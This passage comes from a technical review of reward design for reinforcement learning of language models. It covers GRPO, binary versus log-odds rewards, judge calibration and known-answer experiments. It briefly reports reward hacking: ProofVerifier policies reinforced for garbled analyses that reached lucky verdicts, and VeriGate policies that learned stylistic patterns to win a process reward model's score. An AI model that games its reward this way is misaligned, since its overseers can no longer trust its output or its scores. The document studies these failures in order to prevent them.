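That prediction assumes that the algorithm knows the exact success rate and finds the best policy in every round. In practice, at this rate, over 99% of groups of eight would contain no success, so the policy would usually receive no signal.

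Mroueh proves that if the starting success rate is strictly between 0 and 1, any rate at which the process settles is higher. A policy that starts at zero stays there. The process may also not settle. With β = 5 and a starting rate of 0.1%, the formula gives 35% after one round, 0.15% after two and 14% after three. The rate swings because rare successes get a very large weight, which makes them common. Their weight then shrinks, and the KL penalty pulls the policy back.

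Mroueh trained a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. The model's success rate on 1,319 test questions rose from 21% to 37.5% in one pass through the training data. Among the individual questions he tracked, the success rate rose quickly on some, oscillated on others, and barely moved on those with no initial success.

The experiment supports the direction of the effect predicted by the analysis more than its size. With β = 0.1, the value used in training, the formula predicts a final success rate close to 100% for any question that the starting model solved at least once in 50 attempts. The analysis also leaves out clipping, a standard part of GRPO that limits how far the policy can move on one batch.

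### Using binary rewards as labels

A binary reward can also serve as a class label. *Rewards as Labels* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes this because of how GRPO reuses a batch. GRPO often makes several updates from the same responses, and by the second update the policy has changed. It corrects for this by multiplying each token's weight by the token's current probability divided by its probability when sampled.

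In a correct response, a token that has become less likely gets a smaller push upwards, although it needs a larger one. In an incorrect response, a token that has become more likely gets a larger push downwards, with no upper limit. Zhai and colleagues measured both effects and found that the strongest distortions affected few tokens. In correct responses, 0.22% of tokens had lost more than a fifth of their probability, and their average gradient was 0.69 instead of about 1. In incorrect responses, 0.34% had gained more than a fifth, and their average gradient was 1.36. About 94% of tokens had a gradient close to 1.

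Their method, REAL, computes a score z for each response: the average change in the log-probability of its tokens since sampling. It then minimises

log(1 + Σ exp(−z/τ)) + log(1 + Σ exp(z/τ))

The first sum covers the correct responses and the second the incorrect ones. The loss falls as correct responses become more likely and incorrect ones less likely. No response can have a weight above 1/τ, which is 2 when τ = 0.5.

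For a group with one success in eight, REAL initially gives the success four times the weight of each failure, compared with seven times under GRPO. REAL also updates the policy on uniform groups, in which every response gets the same reward. If all eight responses are wrong, the second term still makes each of them less likely, although the group contains no example of what the policy should do instead.

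A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 43.1% on six maths benchmarks when trained with GRPO, 45.9% with a variant called DAPO, 51.9% with GSPO, which applies the probability ratio to whole responses, and 52.6% with REAL. REAL led GSPO by only 0.7 points, but scores varied by 9.5 points across the four algorithms even though all of them used binary rewards. Experiments that compare forms of reward therefore need to hold the algorithm fixed.

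### Rewarding a lucky verdict

A binary reward for the final answer gives the same credit to sound reasoning and to a lucky guess. Luck matters most when the answer is Yes or No, since a random guess is right half the time. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *ProofVerifier*, where they used reinforcement learning to train language models to check mathematical proofs. The policy, itself a verifier, writes a long analysis of a proof and ends with a verdict, and the reward depends only on whether the verdict matches the label.

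Some analyses contained repeated phrases, loops or abrupt conclusions but still reached the right verdict. Once training rewarded these analyses, they became more common. In the collapses that Yang and colleagues inspected, severe degradation often followed the first visible signs within about 5 to 10 training steps.

Response length caused a second instability. GRPO divides each response's update by the response's length, so each token in a short response counts for more. Early in training, the models tended to accept proofs after a short, superficial check, and GRPO reinforced this until the analyses were almost empty. DAPO gives every token in the group equal weight, so longer responses have more total influence. With DAPO, the analyses became longer and more repetitive.

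Yang and colleagues mixed the two weightings, 60% GRPO and 40% DAPO. They also had another language model check for garbled text, and withheld the reward from any analysis it flagged. It flagged between 0.6% and 2% of outputs in one sampled interval. With both changes, training stayed stable for more than 300 steps. The largest model's accuracy on a human-labelled test set rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

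The token weighting causes the length problem, which could also occur with a continuous reward. The luck comes from sampling the verdict. If a garbled analysis leaves the model undecided, with a probability of 0.5 on the right verdict, a binary reward is 1 half the time. Using the probability itself as the reward would give 0.5 every time, less than a sound analysis would receive. Yang and colleagues kept the binary reward, so their experiments do not test this alternative.

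### The noise in a sampled verdict

Sampling a judge's verdict adds random noise to the reward. If a judge gives all eight responses to a prompt the same verdict probability, p = 0.6, then using p as the reward gives them equal rewards, and the policy correctly learns nothing from the group. With sampled verdicts, there is a 98% chance that some responses receive 1 and others 0. Normalisation then turns this random split into a full-sized update.

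The added noise has an exact size. Let V be the sampled verdict (1 or 0), b a fixed baseline and g one component of the gradient ∇ log π for the response. The response contributes (V − b) · g to the update with a sampled verdict and (p − b) · g with p as the reward. The averages are equal, but the variances differ:

variance with V = variance with p + average of p(1 − p) · g²

The last term is never negative. It is largest when p is 0.5 and nearly zero when p is close to 0 or 1. Averaging k independent verdicts divides the term by k, and using p as the reward removes it. When GRPO divides by a standard deviation computed from the same verdicts, the two averages are no longer exactly equal, but the sampling noise remains.

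Taking the judge's more probable verdict also removes the noise, but it changes the average reward, because a p of 0.6 becomes a reward of 1. None of these choices corrects a judge whose p is wrong. For a judge that reasons before answering, p may also vary between lines of reasoning. If each line ends in near-certainty, reading p after one line removes little of the noise, so the developer has to average p over several.

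### Small differences at full strength

Continuous rewards rarely give every response in a group the same reward, because a judge almost never assigns exactly the same probability to two different responses. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA consider this an advantage of their log-odds reward because it means there is "always some training signal". But that signal does not necessarily reflect a difference in quality.

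If four responses score 0.501, 0.500, 0.500 and 0.499, their standard deviation is about 0.0007 and their normalised weights are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Scores of 51, 50, 50 and 49 give the same weights. The policy update is therefore equally strong whether the scores reflect a real difference in quality or a slight variation in wording.

The constant that prevents division by zero offers some protection. If GRPO adds 0.00001 to the variance, as in Mroueh's calculations, the weights for the first group shrink to ±0.31. But for scores of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49, the highest and lowest still get weights of ±1.29. Developers can also skip dividing by the standard deviation, so that the size of the differences matters again. Some developers of image models replace the scores with pairwise comparisons, which the section on image generation covers.

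With binary rewards, the standard deviation in a group of eight is either zero or at least 0.33, so tiny differences never affect the policy. But if all eight responses are wrong and the judge mistakenly accepts one, that response gets the full weight of +2.65.

### NVIDIA's simulation

Wang and colleagues ran a simulation to find out which responses have the most influence under each form of reward. Each of its 10,000 runs drew 16 values of p, one for each response in an imaginary group. To vary the spread, it divided the range from 0 to 1 into one to five equal bins, chose a bin at random for each response, and drew p from a bell curve centred on that bin. It then normalised the rewards as GRPO does and divided the absolute value of each weight by the group average.

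| Range of p | Log-odds reward | Reward p | Sampled binary verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 3.38 | 1.88 | 1.01 |
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 2.02 | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2.01 | 1.69 | 1.00 |
| Above 0.99 | 3.34 | 1.86 | 1.01 |

With log-odds rewards, a response that the judge is almost certain about has more than three times the average influence, because the log-odds curve is steepest where the judge's probability p is near 0 or 1. Its slope is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at p = 0.5 and 101 at p = 0.99.

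The last column is nearly constant partly because the simulation's values are spread evenly around 0.5. About half the sampled verdicts in a typical group are therefore Yes, which makes all the weights similar. On a hard prompt with one success in eight, a binary reward gives the success four times the average weight. The simulation also left out the most common kind of binary verdict, in which the judge gives its more probable answer.

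The simulation contains no policy and no true quality, so it measures only how much influence a response has. It can't show whether that influence improves the policy, or what happens when p is wrong. It also leaves out how the values of p shift during training, as the policy learns to produce responses that the judge scores highly. Wang and colleagues did train a policy with log-odds, but their main comparison was with a Bradley-Terry model, not with p from the same judge.

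### When all the responses are good, or all are bad

Wang and colleagues also argue that log-odds adapts to how well the policy is doing. The table below gives the normalised weights for three good responses and for three bad ones.

| Reward | p = 0.91 | p = 0.95 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| p | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 | −1.22 | 0 | +1.22 |
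| log p | −1.23 | +0.02 | +1.22 | −1.37 | +0.37 | +1.00 |
| Log-odds | −1.01 | −0.35 | +1.36 | −1.36 | +0.35 | +1.01 |

In the good group, the middle response gets no update when the reward is p, but a negative update when the reward is log-odds. The log-odds of 0.99 are high enough to pull the group's mean above the middle response's reward. Only the best response gets a positive update, which Wang and colleagues describe as exploitation, meaning that the policy concentrates on the best of what it already does well.

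In the bad group, the log-odds of 0.01 pull the mean below the middle response, so the policy moves away from its worst response and towards all the others. Wang and colleagues call this exploration and suggest that switching between the two may help training. Log p behaves like log-odds in the bad group but much like p in the good one.

The argument depends on the values of p being spread evenly around their mean. If they are 0.90, 0.99 and 0.99, for example, log-odds would reinforce two of the three responses. "Exploration" may also be an overstatement, since the policy only chooses among responses it has already produced, all of which the judge rates as bad.

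The more serious objection is that when three responses all satisfy the criterion, the difference between p = 0.95 and p = 0.99 may reflect length, confident phrasing or a familiar layout. Training on log-odds would then make a good response less likely because another was longer. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues already doubted that reward models can make such fine distinctions reliably, and normalisation gives them as much weight as larger ones. Wang and colleagues expect judging one explicit criterion at a time to reduce the influence of irrelevant features, but their simulation doesn't test this.

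VeriGate's experiments show that a learned score can mislead a policy in this way. Agrawal and colleagues trained some models with GRPO using only the process reward model's score as the reward, calculated by multiplying the scores of all the steps. The 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 31% of GSM8K problems, compared with 71% when trained with binary rewards. On a set of hard problems, 1.7% of its answers were correct, and its responses received an average score of 0.51 from the scorer used in training but 0.03 from a different one. The responses overused certain stylistic words and followed a tidy step-by-step format even when the reasoning was wrong.

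The learned score did much less harm to the 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 92.0% of GSM8K problems with that score and 92.3% with binary rewards. The learned score was also a product of step scores, and the experiment did not test the log-odds of a single verdict. It therefore shows that continuous rewards can cause this problem, but not how often a log-odds reward would.

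## Calibration: when the reward model's confidence must be accurate

A reward model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often responses are good, so that 80% of the responses to which it gives p = 0.8 are good. Whether a log-odds reward should separate p = 0.95 from p = 0.99 depends on whether those probabilities are calibrated. The form of the reward determines which calibration errors distort training and which have no effect.

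### Measuring calibration

Suppose a judge scores ten solutions to maths problems. It gives five of them p = 0.9, and three of these are correct. It gives the other five p = 0.2, and one of these is correct. A reliability diagram plots each group's average p against the share of its solutions that are correct. If the judge is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. Here the point for the 0.2 group is on the diagonal, but only 60% of the 0.9 group is correct, so the judge is overconfident about those solutions.

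The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. Researchers sort the predictions into bins, often ten of equal width, and find the gap between average p and the share correct in each bin. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. The gaps here are 0.3 and 0, so the ECE is 0.15.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between p and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. At p = 0.9, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong solution and 0.01 for a correct one.

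The AUROC is a common measure of ranking accuracy, which is separate from calibration. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution gets a higher p than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The table compares the judge with two alternatives on the same ten solutions. Lower is better for the ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for the AUROC.

| Judge | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
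|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for five solutions, 0.2 for the others | 0.15 | 0.245 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 for the same five, 0.2 for the others | 0 | 0.200 | 0.71 |
| 0.4 for every solution | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 |

Lowering 0.9 to 0.6 fixes the calibration without changing the ranking. The judge that always gives 0.4 is also perfectly calibrated, and has a slightly better Brier score than the original, but a policy could learn nothing from its scores. For this reason, *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) reports the ECE but doesn't use it to decide which reward model is better.

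A low ECE can also hide errors that cancel out. In *Calibrated Preference Learning*, Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026) describe a weather forecast that gives a 30% chance of rain in two different situations. If it rains 20% of the time in one and 40% in the other, the forecast looks calibrated when the days are pooled. Similarly, a judge could overrate long answers, underrate short ones and still have an ECE of zero.

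### Bradley-Terry scores across prompts

The difference between two Bradley-Terry scores gives the probability that one response is preferred to the other, and this probability can be checked for calibration. *RewardUQ* (2026) computes the expected calibration error (ECE) of these probabilities and counts every pair in both orders, since a 70% chance that A beats B is also a 30% chance that B beats A. But a model can have perfectly calibrated preference probabilities and still have scores that aren't comparable across prompts, because each prompt's scores contain an arbitrary constant that cancels when one score is subtracted from another.

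Agnihotri and Kapoor tested such a score as an estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. They passed the raw scores of Skywork-Reward-V2, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 26 million preference pairs, through σ. The resulting probability was 0.90 where the true rate of correct answers was 0.47, and the ECE was 0.455.

The per-prompt constants do contain some information, however. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) used six reward models to pick the best 30% of responses from a pool covering 378 prompts, then checked the choices against human ratings of helpfulness from 0 to 4. The responses selected by raw score had an average rating of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random choice. They then subtracted from each score the average score of other responses to the same prompt. This left the rankings within each prompt unchanged but lowered the average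 rating of the selected responses by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The three models trained on pairwise preferences were among those whose selections got worse, so their raw scores had contained some information about which prompts had good responses, although the pairwise loss does not require it.

Training can add this information deliberately. In a second experiment, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small Qwen3 models to predict rating differences between responses to the same prompt, with or without an extra term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the extra term raised the average rating of the selected responses by 0.118 points but lowered accuracy within prompts from 76.1% to 75.3%. Annotators can also compare responses to different prompts, as *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) recommends.

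The word "calibration" sometimes has another meaning in this literature. *InfAlign* (2024) calls a reward model calibrated if a response's score matches its rank among the starting model's responses to the same prompt. Checking this doesn't require knowing whether the responses are good.

### Which errors training notices

Let ℓ be the accurate log-odds that a response is good, and suppose the judge reports

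reported log-odds = a · ℓ + b

with the same a and b for every response to a prompt. A scale factor a above 1 makes the judge overconfident in both directions. A positive offset b makes it lenient. If the reward is the log-odds, GRPO's normalisation removes b, which is the same for the whole group, and also a, provided that a is positive. The two may even differ from prompt to prompt. A judge that is too lenient on hard problems and too strict on easy ones would give the same updates as an accurate one.

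The other forms of reward do not have this property. Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted a scale and offset for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen judge on 1,024 labelled answers to maths problems. To correct the judge, one multiplies its log-odds by 0.718 and subtracts 0.799. The judge itself therefore has a = 1.39 and b = 1.11, and its 0.9 corresponds to an accurate probability of 0.69. Here are the normalised weights that an accurate judge and this one would give to four responses:

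| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate p | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Reported p | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.12 |
| Log-odds, either judge | +1.39 | +0.26 | −0.26 | −1.39 |
| Reward p, accurate judge | +1.37 | +0.34 | −0.34 | −1.37 |
| Reward p, Qwen judge | +1.04 | +0.60 | −0.04 | −1.60 |
| Binary, accurate judge | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
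| Binary, Qwen judge | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |

With p as the reward, the best response loses some of its advantage because the judge's probabilities bunch together near 1. The binary reward does worse, because the offset means training now reinforces the third response, which is more likely bad than good. If b were 0, a · ℓ would be positive exactly when ℓ is, so a threshold at 0.5 would give the right verdicts for any positive scale factor. With this judge's offset, the threshold accepts every response whose accurate probability is above 0.31.

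If the algorithm subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the offset still cancels out of a log-odds reward, but the scale factor a remains. This has the same effect as changing the KL coefficient from β to β/a. For this judge, β = 0.1 would behave like β = 0.072.

None of this helps when the error depends on the response. Suppose the judge adds 1 to the log-odds of long answers only. With a log-odds reward and β = 1, this raises the probability of a long answer relative to a short one of the same quality by a factor of 2.7. With p as the reward, the error is largest for doubtful answers, where, for example, p rises from 0.5 to 0.73. A binary reward changes only for answers that the error pushes over the threshold, and it changes from 0 to 1.

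Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a reward model's errors will harm training. It includes any offset shared across responses, even though normalising a log-odds reward would remove it, and it can fail to detect a preference for long answers, which damages training under every form of reward.

Perfect calibration does not guarantee correct updates either. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025), which trains reward models for software agents, argues that using a calibrated score as the reward gives the same average update as using true correctness. The judge that always gives 0.4 is a counterexample. It is calibrated, but a constant reward gives an average update of zero. The claim also requires that, among responses with the same score, correctness be unrelated to the direction in which each response moves the policy.

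### Thresholds, sums, comparisons and abstention

Calibration matters most when no later step removes the scale and offset of the reward model's output. One example is thresholding, which developers use to produce binary rewards or to filter training data.

Calibration also matters when several rewards are added together. Suppose one judge rates correctness and another politeness, and the reward is the sum of their log-odds. If the politeness judge has a scale factor of 2, politeness counts double, and normalising the total afterwards does not undo this. Offsets cancel in a sum of log-odds, but not in a sum of log p. If the politeness judge is lenient and gives nearly every response a p close to 1, its log p hardly varies, so politeness barely affects the total. Developers could normalise each judge's rewards before adding them, but then a quality on which the responses barely differ would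 have as much influence as one on which they differ widely.

A judge's scores must be calibrated across prompts when developers use them to select data from a pool, as in *Poolwise*, and when training does not divide rewards by their standard deviation. Without that division, prompts on which the judge is more overconfident get larger updates.

With abstention, the system acts on a verdict only if the judge's confidence is high enough and otherwise passes the response to a person. If developers accept a 10% risk of error and trust every Yes with p of at least 0.9, the uncorrected Qwen judge would exceed that risk even at the threshold, where an answer has a 31% chance of being wrong.

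### From hard verdicts to measured confidence

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues argued that the probability of Yes is a better score for ranking solutions than a plain Yes or No, because it includes the verifier's confidence. Their main experiments compare their verifiers with other kinds, not with the same verifier's verdicts turned into 1 or 0, so the results support the whole design more than this claim. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) also prefers the probability, because sampled verdicts leave many ties. It computes this probability by adding up the probabilities of all tokens that express Yes and dividing by the total for Yes and No.

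Later work has found these probabilities less reliable as measures of confidence. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested a judge on 490 pairs of responses. The judge's token probabilities that response A was better were mostly above 0.8 or below 0.2. Where they averaged 0.03, A won 31% of the time. When the judge was asked to state a probability in words, the average gap between prediction and outcome was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. Both averages give every bin equal weight, however few pairs it contains. However, where the stated probabilities averaged 0.69, A won only 46% of the time.

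*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be calibrated when its stated confidence is not, and vice versa. *VERDI* (2026) finds that token probabilities are often uninformative and derives confidence from the checks a judge makes while reaching its verdict, such as whether a source supports each claim.

Training a model as a judge usually improves both its accuracy and its calibration. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports that Qwen-2.5-32B, before training as a judge, had an ECE of 0.267 and an accuracy of 69.6% on RewardBench. Two reward models of the same size had ECEs of 0.106 and 0.052, with accuracies of 81.0% and 90.9%. Thies and colleagues also find that calibration and accuracy correlate strongly, though not perfectly, across reward models.

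Shum and colleagues show how far the two can come apart. They trained verifiers with different proportions of successful and failed attempts at fixing software, and tested them on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash:

| Successes to failures in training | ECE | AUROC | Problems solved by the best-scored of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.805 | 62.0% |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.789 | 61.0% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.789 | 61.6% |
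| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.778 | 60.2% |

The ECE more than quadruples between the top and bottom rows, while the ranking hardly changes. A constant offset in the log-odds would explain much of this. If the ratio of successes to failures changes from 2:1 to 1:8 but each group otherwise looks the same, a well-fitted verifier's log-odds fall by log 16, or 2.8, for every response. This shift would not change a normalised log-odds reward. The ECE doesn't rise steadily down the table, though, so an offset can't be the whole explanation.

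Confidence is also harder to read from a judge that reasons before giving its verdict, because the probability of Yes then mainly reflects the conclusion it has just reached. Zhang and colleagues average this probability over 32 separate lines of reasoning, which can recover the judge's uncertainty. For two wrong solutions that a classifier scored at 0.83 and 0.84, their reasoning verifier averaged 0.44 and 0.25. These are selected examples, and the paper mainly reports accuracy and the share of problems solved, not calibration.

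*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested 14 models, including the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on a benchmark for judges. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) cites this work for the finding that judges express more confidence than their accuracy supports, and proposes reading confidence from the judge's internal activations with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to labelled examples.

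### Correcting the probabilities

The usual remedies adjust p after training. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compares three of them. Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a single fitted number. Platt scaling fits a scale factor and an offset. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never decreases, so it can correct more complicated errors but needs more data.

Adjusting a single temperature is sometimes enough to calibrate a reward model. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a trained answer checker that became almost perfectly calibrated with a temperature of 1.75, which lowers a predicted probability of 0.9 to 0.78.

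Temperature and Platt scaling have no effect on training with a normalised log-odds reward if their constants are the same within each group, because normalisation already removes the errors they correct. They do change training with p or log p, and Platt scaling can change binary verdicts. Neither method can correct a preference for long answers, because both adjust p without using the response.

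A correction fitted on one kind of task may also fail on another. Agnihotri and Kapoor compared the Qwen judge with a "decision model", which their company built on the same Qwen base and trained to give probabilities for a list of options. They fitted Platt scaling to each on maths answers and then applied it unchanged elsewhere:

| Task | Qwen judge, ECE before | after | Decision model, ECE before | after |
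|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (used for the fit) | 0.133 | 0.062 | 0.084 | 0.048 |
| General knowledge | 0.094 | 0.115 | 0.096 | 0.074 |
| Following instructions | 0.199 | 0.300 | 0.086 | 0.075 |
| Graduate-level science | 0.100 | 0.110 | 0.118 | 0.088 |
| Code | 0.211 | 0.233 | 0.162 | 0.142 |

The correction worsened the Qwen judge's calibration on every new task and improved the decision model's. Both remained poorly calibrated on code. Before the correction, only 74% of the programs that the decision model scored above 0.9 were correct, perhaps because a model that reads code without running it can't predict every failed test. Refitting the correction on 100 labelled programs reduced the decision model's ECE on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

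### Calibration while the policy changes

A fixed correction can become inaccurate during training even if the judge evaluates each solution as well as before. If a policy's success rate rises from 17% to 50%, and correct and wrong responses each look the same as before, the accurate log-odds that a response is correct rise by 1.6 for every response.

Agnihotri and Kapoor tracked calibration during reinforcement learning by checking all 25,600 responses in each run against the answer key. The policy was Qwen3-1.7B, and the Platt fits used labelled answers from four other models. Over 100 training steps, the decision model had an ECE of 0.074 and the Qwen judge 0.141. The decision model's average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true success rate, and there was no sign that the policy had learned to exploit the decision model.

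When Agnihotri and Kapoor trained only on problems that the policy mostly failed, the decision model went from underestimating the share of correct answers to overestimating it. Its average probability of a correct answer was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. Differences in success rate could explain both errors. Of the answers used for the fit, 36% were correct. The success rate was higher on the full set of problems, which would make the model too strict, and lower on the hard problems, which would make it too lenient. Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest refitting on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems, but have not yet tested this.

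Both runs were short and used one small policy on maths. They show that calibration can last through 100 steps of training, but they don't show that it would last under heavy optimisation against the judge.

### Does better calibration train a better policy?

The evidence so far does not settle whether better calibration itself improves training. Shum and colleagues trained policies with two verifiers that were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts. Training improved steadily with the better calibrated verifier, which had a third of the other's expected calibration error (ECE), and collapsed with the other. But the better calibrated verifier also had an AUROC 0.095 higher and had learned from more varied data.

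Their later comparison has the same weakness. A policy trained with their final reward model solved 33.0% of problems on a multilingual software benchmark, compared with 21.0% for one trained with a "poorly calibrated" reward model. The poorly calibrated model was trained on about 5,000 examples instead of 100,000, and it also ranked attempts less well.

Agnihotri and Kapoor come closer to a controlled test, since their two judges share a base model, a prompt and a calibration procedure. The policy trained with the decision model solved 76.8% of 500 maths problems, and the one trained with the Qwen judge solved 75.5%. With a single run for each, the 95% interval for the difference is −0.5 to +3.1 points. The decision model also ranked answers better during training, with an AUROC of 0.956 against 0.943, so even a clear difference in problems solved would not have isolated the effect of calibration.

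A cleaner experiment would train two policies with the same judge, one on the judge's raw p and the other on p after Platt scaling. Both runs would start with the same ranking of responses, so any difference between the policies would come from the calibration.

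## Experiments that score against a known answer

When every prompt has a known correct answer, researchers can change the form of the reward while keeping the standard of correctness fixed. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did this at Meta with two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, on four data sets. MATH (about 7,000 training examples) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000) contain maths problems with short answers. NuminaProof (about 50,000) contains proofs, and Alpaca (also about 50,000) contains mostly long written replies to instructions.

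### Six rewards from one known answer

Earlier papers had proposed several of these rewards for training reasoning without a verifier. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced VeriFree, which rewards the policy with the probability of the known answer. *RLPR* (2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2025) introduced JEPO, which scores several lines of reasoning as a group.

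In the table, p₁ to p_T are the probabilities the policy gives to the T tokens of the known answer after its own reasoning. The last column uses Tim's problem. Suppose "34" consists of the tokens "3" and "4", and the policy is about to answer "32", so it gives "3" a probability of 0.9 and "4" only 0.02.

| Reward | Formula | Reward in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1 if the sampled answer equals the known one, otherwise 0 | 1 in 1.8% of samples |
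| Probability (VeriFree) | p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T | 0.018 |
| Average probability (RLPR) | (p₁ + … + p_T) / T | 0.46 |
| Log-probability | log p₁ + … + log p_T | −4.0 |
| Average log-probability | (log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T | −2.0 |
| JEPO | log of the answer's average probability over the group | depends on the group |

Average probability pays almost half the maximum here, although the policy will almost certainly give a wrong answer.

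*NOVER* (2025) proposes a reward closely related to the average log-probability. As Kwiatkowski and colleagues describe it, the reward uses the geometric mean of the tokens' perplexities. A token's perplexity is 1/p, so this mean equals exp(−average log-probability), and it ranks lines of reasoning for the same prompt in the same order as the average log-probability does. *NOVER* reports a 7.7% advantage over a model of the same size trained on the outputs of larger reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. That result compares reinforcement learning with imitation, so it is of little help in choosing a form of reward.

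JEPO weights each line of reasoning by how much the group's reward would fall if that line were removed. Suppose four lines give the known answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The group's reward is the log of their average, log 0.24, or −1.43. Without the good line it would be −3.91, so that line gets a weight of +2.48. Without one of the bad lines it would be −1.16, so each bad line gets −0.27. If each line were instead weighted by its own log-probability minus the average of the other three, the weights would be +3.81 and −1.27, a ratio of three to one rather than about nine to one. JEPO therefore penalises failed attempts much less, relative to its reward for a success.

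Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other responses in the group but does not divide by the standard deviation. They used groups of 32 responses for short answers and 4 for long ones, and repeated the short-answer runs with groups of 4 to include JEPO.

The "binary" baseline has three reward levels: 100 for a correct answer, 10 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise. The runs on short answers also used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001. RLOO does not rescale rewards, so this penalty is a hundred times weaker relative to a reward of 100 than to a reward of 1. The baseline therefore differs from the probability reward in more than whether the answer is sampled.

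### Results on short answers

| Llama on MATH | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17.1 | 10.8 | 67.3 |
| Exact match | 42.7 | 41.4 | 13.9 |
| Probability | 44.2 | 41.4 | 7.1 |
| Average probability | 44.0 | 38.4 | 3.0 |
| Log-probability | 43.3 | 34.7 | 2.2 |
| Average log-probability | 43.7 | 34.8 | 2.3 |
| Supervised training, no reasoning | 14.4 | 10.0 | 2.6 |

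For greedy accuracy, the policy always writes its most probable next token. For sampled accuracy, it draws each token according to its probability. The perplexity in the last column measures how well the policy predicts the known answer. A perplexity of 2.2 means that the policy gives a typical token of that answer a probability of about 45%, and 13.9 means about 7%.

All five rewards produce nearly the same greedy accuracy. When answers are sampled instead, accuracy falls by 8.6 points for the policy trained on log-probability and by 1.3 points for the one trained on exact match. This difference is expected, because rewarding log-probability trains a policy to spread probability across answers in proportion to its uncertainty instead of putting it all on the most likely one. On DeepScaleR with Qwen, the log-probability policy's accuracy falls even more, from 37.9% to 25.8%.

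*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* found that log-probability rewards did poorly on MATH, and Kwiatkowski and colleagues think sampling was the reason. Their own results fit this explanation, since the deficit disappears when the policy answers greedily. Greedy decoding therefore avoids the problem for developers who need a single answer, but not for those who want many varied samples.

The low perplexity mainly confirms that training worked, because log-probability rewards optimise almost exactly this quantity. It does show that reasoning helped, since supervised training without reasoning only lowered perplexity to 2.6. A policy with low perplexity might also give more useful confidence estimates, but the experiments did not measure calibration.

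With groups of 32, Kwiatkowski and colleagues say, all the rewards based on probability or log-probability beat exact match. The greedy accuracies show an exception:

| | Exact match, groups of 32 | Probability, 32 | Log-probability, 32 | Exact match, groups of 4 | Probability, 4 | Log-probability, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7 | 44.2 | 43.3 | 42.1 | 40.5 | 40.6 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9 | 56.5 | 56.8 | 53.2 | 54.6 | 51.7 |
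| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6 | 31.8 | 32.4 | 26.2 | 27.0 | 28.9 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3 | 38.7 | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.6 | 36.2 |

On DeepScaleR with Qwen, log-probability trails exact match slightly even with groups of 32. With groups of 4, it trails in three of the four settings. Each figure is an average of only two runs, and the reported spread between runs reaches 2.4 points with groups of 32 and 2.7 with groups of 4. Most of the gaps between the two rewards are smaller than this spread. The exception is Llama on DeepScaleR, where log-probability leads by 3.9 points with groups of 32 and 2.8 with groups of 4. The more cautious wording in the paper's abstract, "comparable or better", fits the results better, though "comparable" alone would describe most of them.

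JEPO's results are consistent with its milder treatment of failed reasoning. With groups of 4, its sampled accuracy was 3.5 to 6.2 points higher than plain log-probability's in all four settings, but still lower than the probability reward's. Its greedy accuracy was higher than log-probability's in three settings and lower in one. Kwiatkowski and colleagues judge that the difference in greedy accuracy doesn't justify JEPO's extra complexity.

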